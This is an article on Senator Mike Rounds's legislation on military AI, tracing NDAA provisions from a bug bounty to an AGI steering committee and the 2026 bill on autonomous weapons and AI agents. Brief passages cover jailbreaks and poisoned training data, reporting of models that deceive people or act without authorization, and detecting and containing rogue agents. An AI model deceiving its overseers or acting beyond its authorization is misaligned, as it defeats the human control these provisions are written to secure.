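# Mike Rounds's legislation on artificial intelligence in defense and national security

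## Rounds's role in the Senate and his case for rapid military adoption of AI

Mike Rounds, a Republican, has represented South Dakota in the United States Senate since January 2015. He was the state's governor from 2003 to 2011, and on November 3, 2026, he won a third Senate term with 60.5 percent of the vote against an independent, Brian Bengs. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially its military use, has become one of his main subjects. He has shaped AI policy mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money.

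Rounds holds two posts relevant to military AI, one with much more power than the other. The Senate AI Caucus is an informal bipartisan group that cannot write or advance bills. According to the Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republican Rob Portman of Ohio founded it in 2019, and Rounds later replaced Portman as co-chair. Portman left the Senate in January 2023. By that March, Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense* described Rounds as the caucus's top Republican.

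The Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity helps write law and oversees military cyber forces and cyber policy. Rounds has led its Republicans since it was created in 2017. He chaired it until 2021, was ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) for the next four years, and became chairman again in January 2025. Its senior Democrat is Jacky Rosen of Nevada.

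### How an idea becomes defense law

In a normal year an idea for the NDAA goes through these stages:

1. Subcommittees hold hearings on the administration's request and draft their parts of the bill. Rounds chaired one such hearing, on US Cyber Command, on April 9, 2025, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).
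2. The full Armed Services Committee combines the drafts, votes on amendments and approves a single bill, the committee text, which is not yet law. It also publishes a report. Instructions that appear only there, known as report language, lack the force of statute.
3. The full Senate takes up the bill, and any senator can propose amendments.
4. The House passes its own version, and negotiators from the two chambers settle on one text. A provision that only one chamber wanted can change or disappear here. Both chambers then vote again.
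5. The president signs the result.

Putting an order in statute rather than only in a committee report lets senators cite the law when they question an agency's compliance. At a hearing on May 13, 2026, Armed Services chairman Roger Wicker complained that the Department of Energy had requested no new money for a nuclear cruise missile warhead, although Congress had ordered faster work on it in the previous year's NDAA. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that the work was continuing at pace with existing funds. "At pace is not what the statute calls for", Wicker answered, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026).

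Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a senator who gets a measure into the bill can be fairly sure of a vote on it. Few standalone AI bills have that advantage. In July 2024, when the committee text contained dozens of provisions on AI and other new technology, Rounds told Axios, "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." He expected each committee to deal with AI in its own field. That September, he predicted that the NDAA would be "chock full" of AI measures for years, Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. Rounds presented this as a strength because Congress could keep revisiting a technology that keeps changing.

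The caucus's history supports him. The caucus counts 15 of its bills as enacted and names five. Four became law as sections of the NDAA for fiscal 2021, and the fifth passed in a year-end spending package. All five predate his time as co-chair. Events in 2026 also support him. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quoted the Senate majority leader, John Thune, South Dakota's other senator, as saying that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me". Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

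### How much credit one senator can take

Legislating through the NDAA makes it harder to tell which provisions a senator wrote, because the bill runs to many hundreds of pages and the Senate committee does much of its drafting in closed session.

The best evidence is a bill that Rounds sponsored under his own name, because readers can compare it with a later National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to see how much of it was included. AIP's *Mike Rounds*, a profile on the American Institute of Physics website, lists one such bill from July 31, 2025. S. 2604 would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

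Often Rounds introduced no separate bill, and the only evidence that a provision is his is a statement from his office. The claim may well be true, since a subcommittee chairman can put text into the NDAA without introducing it separately, but his office has an interest in crediting him. It lists other items as "Rounds-supported", which establishes that he backed them but not who wrote them. Other senators, House members or the administration write much of every NDAA, including its AI sections, and a vote for the whole bill does not make Rounds its author.

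Votewiser's *Mike Rounds SD Republican Senator* credits Rounds with 65 bills and resolutions in the Congress that began in January 2025, none of which had become law by November 29, 2026. A count of enacted bills misses any text passed as part of another bill, which is how Rounds's proposals usually become law.

### The Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

Rounds also helped write the Senate's one attempt at an overall plan for AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, brought him into a four-member working group with Heinrich and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Goss (2023) reported on the choice that September in *South Dakota senator eyes guardrails for artificial intelligence amid technology's rapid advancement*. Over the following months the group held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, where senators questioned company heads, researchers and advocates.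 One covered national security.

The group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds’ AI Roadmap*, from Rounds's Senate office, describes it as a summary of the forums' findings and a set of topics for committees to consider. It was not a bill, which fits Rounds's view that no megabill was coming. Its best-known figure, $32 billion a year, was for non-defense AI. On defense, the four senators backed more money for AI work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and encouraged committees to strengthen the use of AI in US cyber operations. They wanted a better definition of AGI and an assessment of how likely and how dangerous it was. They also asked committees to consider whether to write parts of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons into law, the question behind much of the 2026 dispute over military AI.

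### His case for speed

In March 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Rounds set out the core of his argument in response, telling Fox News that a pause could leave the United States six months to a year behind unless China showed evidence of pausing too. He doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on rival countries, but he called the signers "really bright people" and said he wanted to hear their reasoning. The next month, he asked three witnesses at a subcommittee hearing about the idea. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* reported that all three called a pause impracticable and militarily unwise.

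Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with a strong AI model, which gave Rounds a new example for his case. He opened a hearing on March 25 by warning that without quick action "China will not be playing catch up. We will." He wanted the Department of Defense (which has also used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025) to bring commercial AI into its cyber operations in a "secure, but rapid fashion", both to attack and to detect and block intrusions. The transcript is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

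Most of the evidence for urgency at that hearing came from Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems. Tadross testified that China led the United States in data, had caught up in algorithms and trailed only in computing power. He said the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to companies that build large language models in the first half of 2024, while the Pentagon had not launched a new AI program in nearly a decade. His figures should be treated with some caution because Scale AI sells to the Pentagon and stood to gain from the spending he recommended.

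Rounds's questions were mostly about buying and using technology. He criticized continuing resolutions, the stopgap budgets Congress passes when it misses its deadlines, for impeding AI investment that might save lives on the battlefield. He asked what the Defense Department could change in its acquisition policies and whether companies and the military had a standing forum for comparing needs and products. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization, said they had none that was "structured and systematic".

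Rounds's other argument concerns reaction time. In an October 2025 speech, he recalled that US destroyers under Houthi attack in the Red Sea had less than 12 seconds to respond, according to the Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025). That is too little time for a person to deliberate over each shot. At the March hearing, he had distinguished between a person in the loop, who makes the decision; a person on the loop, who has armed the system beforehand; and a person over the loop, who does not engage at all. He asked how far AI would move the military from one to the next.

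The Red Sea example is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for AI. Tadross pointed out that existing ship defenses of this type respond to clear, preset triggers, and that using AI instead would require evaluating the models and retraining them as conditions changed. Rounds also applies his Red Sea reasoning to Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States, which he says will depend on AI to pick out incoming objects.

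Rounds's concerns about competition with China extend well beyond weapons. In the October speech he said that China had close to 3,000 gigawatts of power and was adding more than 300 a year, while the United States was building too little generating capacity to run its AI systems. He also warned that quantum computers could break the codes that protect state secrets. "We cannot lose this race", he said, or "we're going to be speaking Chinese". He told Fox News in 2025 that China should remain a trading partner but without access to American AI and chip technology.

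At the May 2026 Armed Services hearing, Rounds asked Wright and Brandon Williams, who heads the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, how they were using AI through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program. He also asked "what additional resources or authorities would enable you to move more quickly". Williams said the agency would spend about $600 million on AI that year and that the government had once led industry but now had to keep pace with it. Wright warned that complacency could cost the United States its lead, which is close to what Rounds has said elsewhere.

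At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during tests. Rounds also took part in the hearing, according to his office's *Rounds Discusses AI at Senate Banking Committee Hearing* (2026). An official gave KIRO 7 a narrower account, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. Either account supports Rounds's case for giving defenders such tools early, but is also a reason to be careful about where the tools are installed.

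His later statements repeat his earlier position. KOTA Radio's *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he appeared with Anthropic staff on October 2 at South Dakota Mines, a university in Rapid City, where he urged continued investment and stressed public trust. On November 21, after a panel at the Halifax International Security Forum, he wrote in a post reproduced by Votewiser that it was critical to "remain ahead of our adversaries in implementing this technology". Neither KOTA Radio's account nor the post includes any comment from him on the AI security incidents of 2026, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed his view of how fast to adopt AI.

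### The objection to a race

At the March 2025 hearing, Rosen said she wanted guardrails alongside tests of what the models can do, and warned that people's lives are at stake if no human stays in the loop. Rounds can accept much of that without giving up his premise, but Mitre's testimony was harder to reconcile with it. Mitre argued that a contest for AGI could produce instability, as the nuclear arms race did, and that the pursuit of superiority "risks triggering rather than deterring conflict". A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive cyber weapon may strike first, or misread an ordinary advance as the start of an attack. If so, moving faster could make the United States less safe even while it stays ahead.

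Rounds responded a few minutes later that "we can't slow down on the development of AI" because competitors would clearly outpace the United States, and he asked how to proceed without losing sight of the dangers. He did not address the claim that the race adds to those dangers, and Mitre did not press him on it. Mitre agreed that the country should stay at the forefront and recommended that the government follow the technology closely, experiment with military uses and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control over an AI system.

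Rounds came closest to an answer in his October 2025 speech, when he said he would like China to become a competitor rather than an adversary, but "it takes two people to agree on that". That remark and his 2023 condition for a pause put the burden on China, and the disagreement is largely about verification. A Chinese slowdown that the United States could confirm would meet his stated condition. He has doubted that anyone could enforce one, and critics of the race would have to show how it could be done.

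The case for rapid military adoption of AI also does not by itself support Rounds's other main claim, that American companies must not slow development. Mitre told the subcommittee that, historically, adopting a new technology has mattered more than being the first to reach a breakthrough. This supports Rounds on procurement but weakens his case against a pause, since the armed forces could keep adopting existing systems while laboratories held off on larger ones. Rounds had acknowledged in 2023 that the open letter left room to improve existing AI, but he doubted whether China would stop too.

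## Provisions on adoption, cybersecurity and testing, 2023 to 2025

The AI provisions Rounds has put into defense law cover how the military adopts AI and what it should find out before doing so. None would slow an AI company. Most direct an official to write a plan, convene a group or run a study by a set date. The results often go only to Congress, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the official complied.

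### Fiscal 2024: the bug bounty

In July 2023 the Senate's four-member AI working group (Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young) proposed an AI amendment to the committee text of that year's defense bill. Rounds told Fox News that it was a "very simple first step". The amendment called for reports from Pentagon officials and financial regulators. It also included a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to find and report flaws in a system. Rounds had worked on that idea for more than a year.

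Rounds said the proposals came from a report that an AI commission had published the previous year. He probably meant the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, although it published its final report in March 2021, earlier than he said.

The NDAA for fiscal 2024, which became law on December 22, 2023, included the bug bounty as section 1542. The section gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer 180 days, until June 19, 2024, to develop a bounty program for "foundational" models that the military was integrating into its work. These are generative models that are trained on broad, unlabeled data and can be used for many tasks with little adjustment. The definition covers the large language models behind chatbots. Defense contracts must allow for participation in the program where appropriate. The officer also had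 a year to brief the congressional defense committees on progress and long-term plans. *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

Under section 1542, the officer "shall develop" the bounty program but only "may carry out" the program, so the Pentagon does not have to run it, even before bringing a model into service. The duty to develop the program also depended on Congress providing money. In *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA*, the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, nevertheless said it was "particularly excited" about the bounty and about a prize competition for watermarking AI-generated content. Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) listed the bounty first among the law's notable AI provisions.

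The rest of the AI subtitle is harder to trace to the four senators. Section 1544 gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days, until April 20, 2024, to produce a long list of plans and guidance, including a strategy for generative AI, an assessment of workforce needs and a plan to put commercial language models on classified networks. Section 1545 ordered a one-year study of weaknesses in military AI, including the risks when several AI systems interact or act more independently. Much of this fits what Rounds told Fox News he wanted to know, including where the Pentagon used AI, how it would coordinate its systems and whether it had people who understood them. But the House had also passed AI provisions, including Representative Marc Molinaro's proposal for a study of military weak points that adversaries could exploit with AI, and section 1544 contains a similar idea.

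Section 1544 also contains the strictest rule in the subtitle. It required a process for checking the Pentagon's AI against a testing framework, fixing whatever failed and, if the fixes did not work, stopping its use until they did. No source credits this rule to Rounds. The enacted AI subtitle does not include the requirement for reports from financial regulators, and Rounds proposed a similar requirement again in August 2024.

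### Fiscal 2025: AI in shipyards

For fiscal 2025, the proposal most clearly tied to Rounds was a pilot program for AI software in the military's shipyards, depots and factories. Axios reported in July 2024 that the committee text required one. On August 27, Rounds released a separate bill for the same purpose. According to the law firm Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024), it would have required the Secretary of Defense to test the "feasibility and advisability" of using AI to improve how these facilities work. Of all Rounds's defense AI proposals, this came closest to ordering the military to use AI for a particular job.

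The separate bill, which Mintz had thought very unlikely to pass, expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The pilot could also have become law through the committee text, but Axios and Mintz were both writing before the House and Senate agreed on the final NDAA, so neither shows whether it was included. Congress returned to the general idea a year later. Lawfare reported that Section 350 of the fiscal 2026 law directs the Army, Navy and Air Force to set up AI pilot programs for ground vehicles, but it did not link them to Rounds.

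The fiscal 2025 committee text also called for an AI working group with US allies, clearer duties for the Pentagon's AI workforce and a budget process that counted the cost of data. The enacted law includes a roadmap for high-performance computing (section 1532) and requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. No source identifies Rounds as the author of these measures.

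### Fiscal 2026: the AGI Steering Committee

The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee is the provision easiest to trace from Rounds's proposal to law. The Armed Services Committee approved its text on July 9, 2025. *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, published by the senator's office, then listed the steering committee among his own provisions.

Rounds introduced S. 2604 on July 31, three weeks after the committee vote. GovInfo (2025), the government's publishing service, lists no action on the separate bill through November 2025 except its referral to the Armed Services Committee. The bill has one cosponsor, Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona, who joined on November 20. It sets out in full an idea that Rounds's office had summarized in two sentences. The name, co-chairs and main tasks match that summary, so the bill is probably close to the committee text.

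The Senate passed its version of the NDAA on October 9 by 77 votes to 20, and the compromise with the House became Public Law 119-60 on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Rounds's proposal is section 1535 of that law, under a new name. The table compares the bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with the enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025).

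| | S. 2604 as introduced | Section 1535 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Scope of the adoption strategy | AGI | "Advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to keep appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse |
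| Human override | Not mentioned | An assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Money | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The membership barely changed. The Deputy Secretary of Defense leads the committee jointly with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members include the deputy heads of the military services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The dates stayed the same. The Secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and must also publish the unclassified part of the report. The arrangement expires on December 31, 2027.

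Negotiators expanded the committee's duties. It must still forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing and plan defenses, but its new first task is to develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems. Negotiators also asked how putting such AI into military networks would affect commanders. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) highlighted this question when the compromise appeared.

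The enacted version drops the definition of AGI, so officials have no agreed test for when the military is dealing with it. But the broader wording also means they cannot put off the work by deciding that AGI is still far away. The enacted version puts more weight on control and less on ways to finance the technology. Rounds deserves credit for the committee, but his bill contains nothing on human override, so it doesn't show that he was responsible for that addition.

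### Whether the committee exists

The Pentagon has published little about the committee. On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's role in competition with China. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee as "nascent" and said Banks wanted it to study China's security practices and what sabotage of frontier models might look like. Banks also requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

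On May 14, after the April 1 deadline had passed, Cameron Stanley, then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and by law a member of the committee, described the Pentagon's AI work to a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covered drone swarms, data centers and seven fast-moving "pacesetting" projects but did not mention the committee. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material as of June 30 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met, but they cautioned that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step.

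This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, since a committee of senior officials can meet without publicity. But the public has seen no policy, strategy or findings from the committee, and the January report will be the first real test of the committee's work. The Pentagon has also renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but says the office's mission and existing programs will continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

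### Cyber Command, network inspection and DeepSeek

Rounds's other main AI proposal for fiscal 2026 addressed the lack of a standing forum for companies and the military, which he had asked about at his March 2025 hearing. *S. 2606* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which he also introduced on July 31, would have required the head of Cyber Command to complete a roadmap for working with industry by August 1, 2026. The roadmap was to cover offensive and defensive operations, consider whether to create a new center for the work, and deal with practical obstacles such as contracts, security clearances, infrastructure costs and the transfer of new tools into use. A briefing to Congress would have been due by November 1, with yearly updates through 2030.

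His office listed the roadmap as part of the committee text, but it probably did not become law as a separate section. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) goes through the law's cyber title almost section by section and doesn't mention the roadmap, though it covers only selected provisions, so the omission is not conclusive. The closest provision it describes is section 1542, which adds AI to an annual review of Cyber Command's budget powers. That review must check whether AI spending matches the milestones in an existing Pentagon roadmap for using AI in cyber operations, a much narrower task than building new partnerships with companies.

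The same uncertainty applies to Rounds's proposal on "full content inspection", which means examining the data that passes through a network as well as its source and destination. His office said the committee text would modernize the Pentagon's policies on this and bring AI into the program, but the Congressional Research Service's summary contains no matching section. Section 1501 does require Cyber Command to coordinate budgets for its cyber forces, a proposal on his office's list that had no AI component.

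The ban on DeepSeek became law, but Rounds's office lists it only among provisions he "supported". According to the office, the committee text barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using large language models from Chinese or other "covered" entities. Section 1532 of the enacted law applies more generally to AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and it names DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. The Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, testing or national security work such as counterterrorism. The law still covers contractors, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

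### Security and model assessment

The fiscal 2026 law's main AI safeguards have no documented link to Rounds, although they fall within his subcommittee's field. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI, covering threats such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days after enactment, or June 16, 2026. Section 1513 extends security requirements to contractors that develop or host AI. The Pentagon must write these requirements into its purchasing rules or take similar action, after weighing the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. Section 1515 adds AI to cybersecurity training, an idea also found in a House Armed Services subcommittee draft.

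Under section 1533, the Pentagon had to form a team by June 1, 2026, to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to complete a common framework for performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Section 1534 required a separate task force by April 2026 for "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems.

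The assessment schedule is slow compared with the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Section 1533 gives the department until January 2028 to finish assessing systems like GenAI.mil and Maven Smart System. Stanley reported that by May 2026 GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Maven, which supports targeting, had more than 50,000 users. Stanley said that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

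Basumallik and colleagues point to another gap. The definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research or testing. Some of the most powerful military AI may have very few users. Offensive cyber tools, which Rounds wants the military to adopt quickly, are a plausible example.

### Do studies and committees achieve anything?

The main AI subtitles of the fiscal 2024 and 2026 laws contain ten sections. By a rough count, four require substantial action beyond setting up a group or writing a plan or study: the rules on staffing and using the AI office's purchasing powers, the watermarking prize competition, the DeepSeek ban and the assessment of major AI systems. Section 1544 of the 2024 law combines many planning requirements with the rule to stop using AI that fails its tests. The other five mainly concern plans, studies or new bodies.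 The bug bounty and the steering committee, the two provisions with the strongest evidence of Rounds's involvement, are among these five.

Mintz saw the same pattern across Congress in 2024, when lawmakers could agree to commission studies and awareness campaigns but struggled to pass prescriptive rules. Basumallik and colleagues warn that Pentagon committees can become "a box-checking exercise". The steering committee has no dedicated staff or budget, its senior members are so busy that they may send subordinates, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. It must also work within a department whose leadership puts speed first. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly.

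The argument for such provisions is that they make the Pentagon prepare for problems it would otherwise neglect and give Congress the information to write better rules later. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. ARI's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* argues that section 1533 puts oversight on a "durable institutional footing". ARI is an advocacy group praising a law it had lobbied on, but it has a point, because a new defense secretary who could rewrite a strategy memo could not repeal a statute.

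Congress's handling of autonomous weapons offers some support for this view. The fiscal 2024 law required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The fiscal 2025 law added annual reports, and section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 law required written notice within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. After three years, lawmakers had enacted only reporting requirements on these weapons, and proposals for firmer limits did not come until the fiscal 2027 bill.

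In December 2023, Congress gave the Pentagon 120 days to create a process for checking its AI and withdrawing systems that failed. Two years later, it ordered a new team to develop an assessment framework within about 18 months. The second order also covers purchasing, so it does not prove that the Pentagon ignored the first. But Congress would have had less reason to issue it if the 2023 process had been working well across the department.

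Rounds's steering committee could still lead to stronger rules if its report is specific enough for Congress to use. The committee will have another 11 months before it expires to update its policies and help put them into practice, but the law requires no further deliverables in that period. Basumallik and colleagues therefore expect progress to depend on pressure from Congress through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. Rounds is well placed to apply that pressure as chairman of the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity.

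## The 2026 dispute over limits on military AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, but it is not yet law. The bill would go beyond the existing reporting requirements on autonomous weapons. Two of its 15 sections on AI (1641 to 1655) would write standards of human control over the use of force into statute.

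The bill followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

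### Agents, contractors and sources

AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Section 1641 would have the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer build a common system for them across the department. The system would include a searchable registry of approved agents, a way to track their use, rules on who may create or change them, and technical standards that let them work together across networks. The officer would also have to evaluate agents before and after deployment. A roadmap would be due by January 15, 2028.

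Section 1642 makes a different official, the Chief Information Officer, responsible for the security of AI agents. The officer would have until December 15, 2027, to issue binding standards on what agents may do, which data and systems they may reach, when staff can revoke an agent's permissions, and how to detect and contain an agent that acts without authorization. The military departments would issue their own guidance by March 15, 2028, and the Pentagon would set the final date for compliance. Many of the agents already in use in May 2026 could run for more than a year and a half before these standards exist.

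Two neighboring sections deal with related risks. Section 1636 would give the Pentagon 180 days to write a strategy for AI that finds software flaws, including how to patch them faster and protect old weapons that are hard to update. Section 1634 would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as a model being stolen, deceiving people, or acting without authorization. Much of the list of reportable incidents matches, nearly word for word, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which New York Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

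Section 1650 has the clearest link to Rounds of the AI sections, and his office lists it among his "major" victories. It would require vendors whose AI produces text or images for the Pentagon to attach sources to the output and flag any sources that are foreign adversary propaganda. That term includes any outlet that a country such as China or Russia even partly owns, funds or directs. Vendors could still train models on such material.

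This duty will be hard to apply to large language models. A model can cite a document that it looks up while answering, but much of its output comes from patterns across its training data and has no single source. The Pentagon would have 180 days to decide how much of an output must come from a propaganda source before the duty applies, and the effect of section 1650 will largely depend on that threshold.

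The other AI sections are mostly about buying, measuring and protecting AI:

| Section | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1643 | Yearly briefings through 2029 on how staff use GenAI.mil |
| 1644 | A forecast of the department's demand for AI, for use in budgets |
| 1645 | A lead official, by March 1, 2027, on attacks that manipulate AI systems |
| 1646 | More models on GenAI.mil, with fewer barriers for small businesses |
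| 1648 | An updated data strategy by September 15, 2027 |
| 1649 | A study of whether reliance on AI weakens combat skills |
| 1651 | A wider DeepSeek ban that names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others |
| 1652 | An inventory of software, data and hardware before any AI contract |
| 1654 | Biosecurity tests before the Pentagon buys certain models, with waivers |
| 1655 | Prototype data centers that can resist foreign states and autonomous AI agents |

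Section 1651 would also ban models derived from the named companies' models, so an American contractor could lose business for fine-tuning a Chinese model.

### How the weapons rules would work

Section 1647 would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. It would also write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but has never clearly defined the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Section 1647 creates two levels, but they describe how dangerous a failure would be, not what a person must do.

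Imagine a drone that patrols an enemy coast and attacks any mobile missile launcher it recognizes, without waiting for approval. Under section 1647 it would go through these stages:

1. **Classification.** The drone could kill people if it failed, so it is Level 2 and the full testing rules apply.
2. **Review before prototyping.** The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or another official whom the Secretary chooses, checks that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. Otherwise it must stop or ask for further instructions. Lawyers carry out a first review.
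3. **Design.** Operators can supervise the drone, stop an attack at any stage and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. The drone shows them enough about its status and reasoning to oversee it. It also records its target data, its decision logic and what the operators did.
4. **Testing.** The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or a designee, ensures that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, perhaps by building decoys or parking launchers beside buses. Later changes to the drone require more testing.
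5. **Review before use.** Officials check the finished drone and lawyers update their review. The approval lasts three years and also covers substantially similar models.
6. **Use.** Suppose the drone selects a fuel truck and an operator stops the attack. The error still goes into a central incident repository, modeled on aviation safety reporting, so that other units can learn from it.

The design duties are weaker than this suggests because they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers build the drone to fly without a radio link because the enemy would jam one, the Pentagon could argue that remote intervention is not appropriate for that design. But its lawyers would have to reconcile this with another part of section 1647, which lacks that qualification and requires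 operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

Most of these duties would not apply to a similar drone that defended a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, because the bill exempts supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. Section 1647 would therefore do little to slow the kind of ship defense that Rounds cites from the Red Sea in arguing for automation. The section also exempts mines, and weapons that home in on an individual target a person has already chosen.

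The nuclear provision would bar the Secretary from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless another statute allowed it.

Section 1653 covers all weapons, including those with no AI. Within 180 days the Secretary would have to issue regulations that preserve a human chain of command and make each decision to use force attributable to a person. For AI weapons, exercises would have to assess automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without questioning it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would also write a doctrine for autonomous warfare, including for fully autonomous units. Section 1653 requires AI weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could loosen that part of the standard by rewriting the directive, which it could not do with section 1647.

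### Who wrote them

Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, his counterpart on the defense spending subcommittee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 8. The Armed Services Committee finished its own bill two days later. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee's language "largely tracks" the Reed–Coons bill and that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

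The texts support this account. Both would create the same new section of title 10 of the US Code, in mostly the same order, with long passages of identical wording. The differences show what changed in committee:

| | Reed–Coons bill | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "Continuous and rigorous" | "Appropriate" |
| Surveillance in the US | Requires a warrant, with an exception for activities that follow applicable law | No warrant rule, same exception |
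| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch | AI may not decide to launch or detonate |
| Weapons without continuous monitoring | Exempt if the Pentagon finds them safer and no defense committee objects within 30 days | No such exemption |
| Testing | Full requirements for all covered systems | Full requirements for Level 2 only |
| Updated legal review | Officials can waive it temporarily for a conflict or compelling national interest | No waiver |

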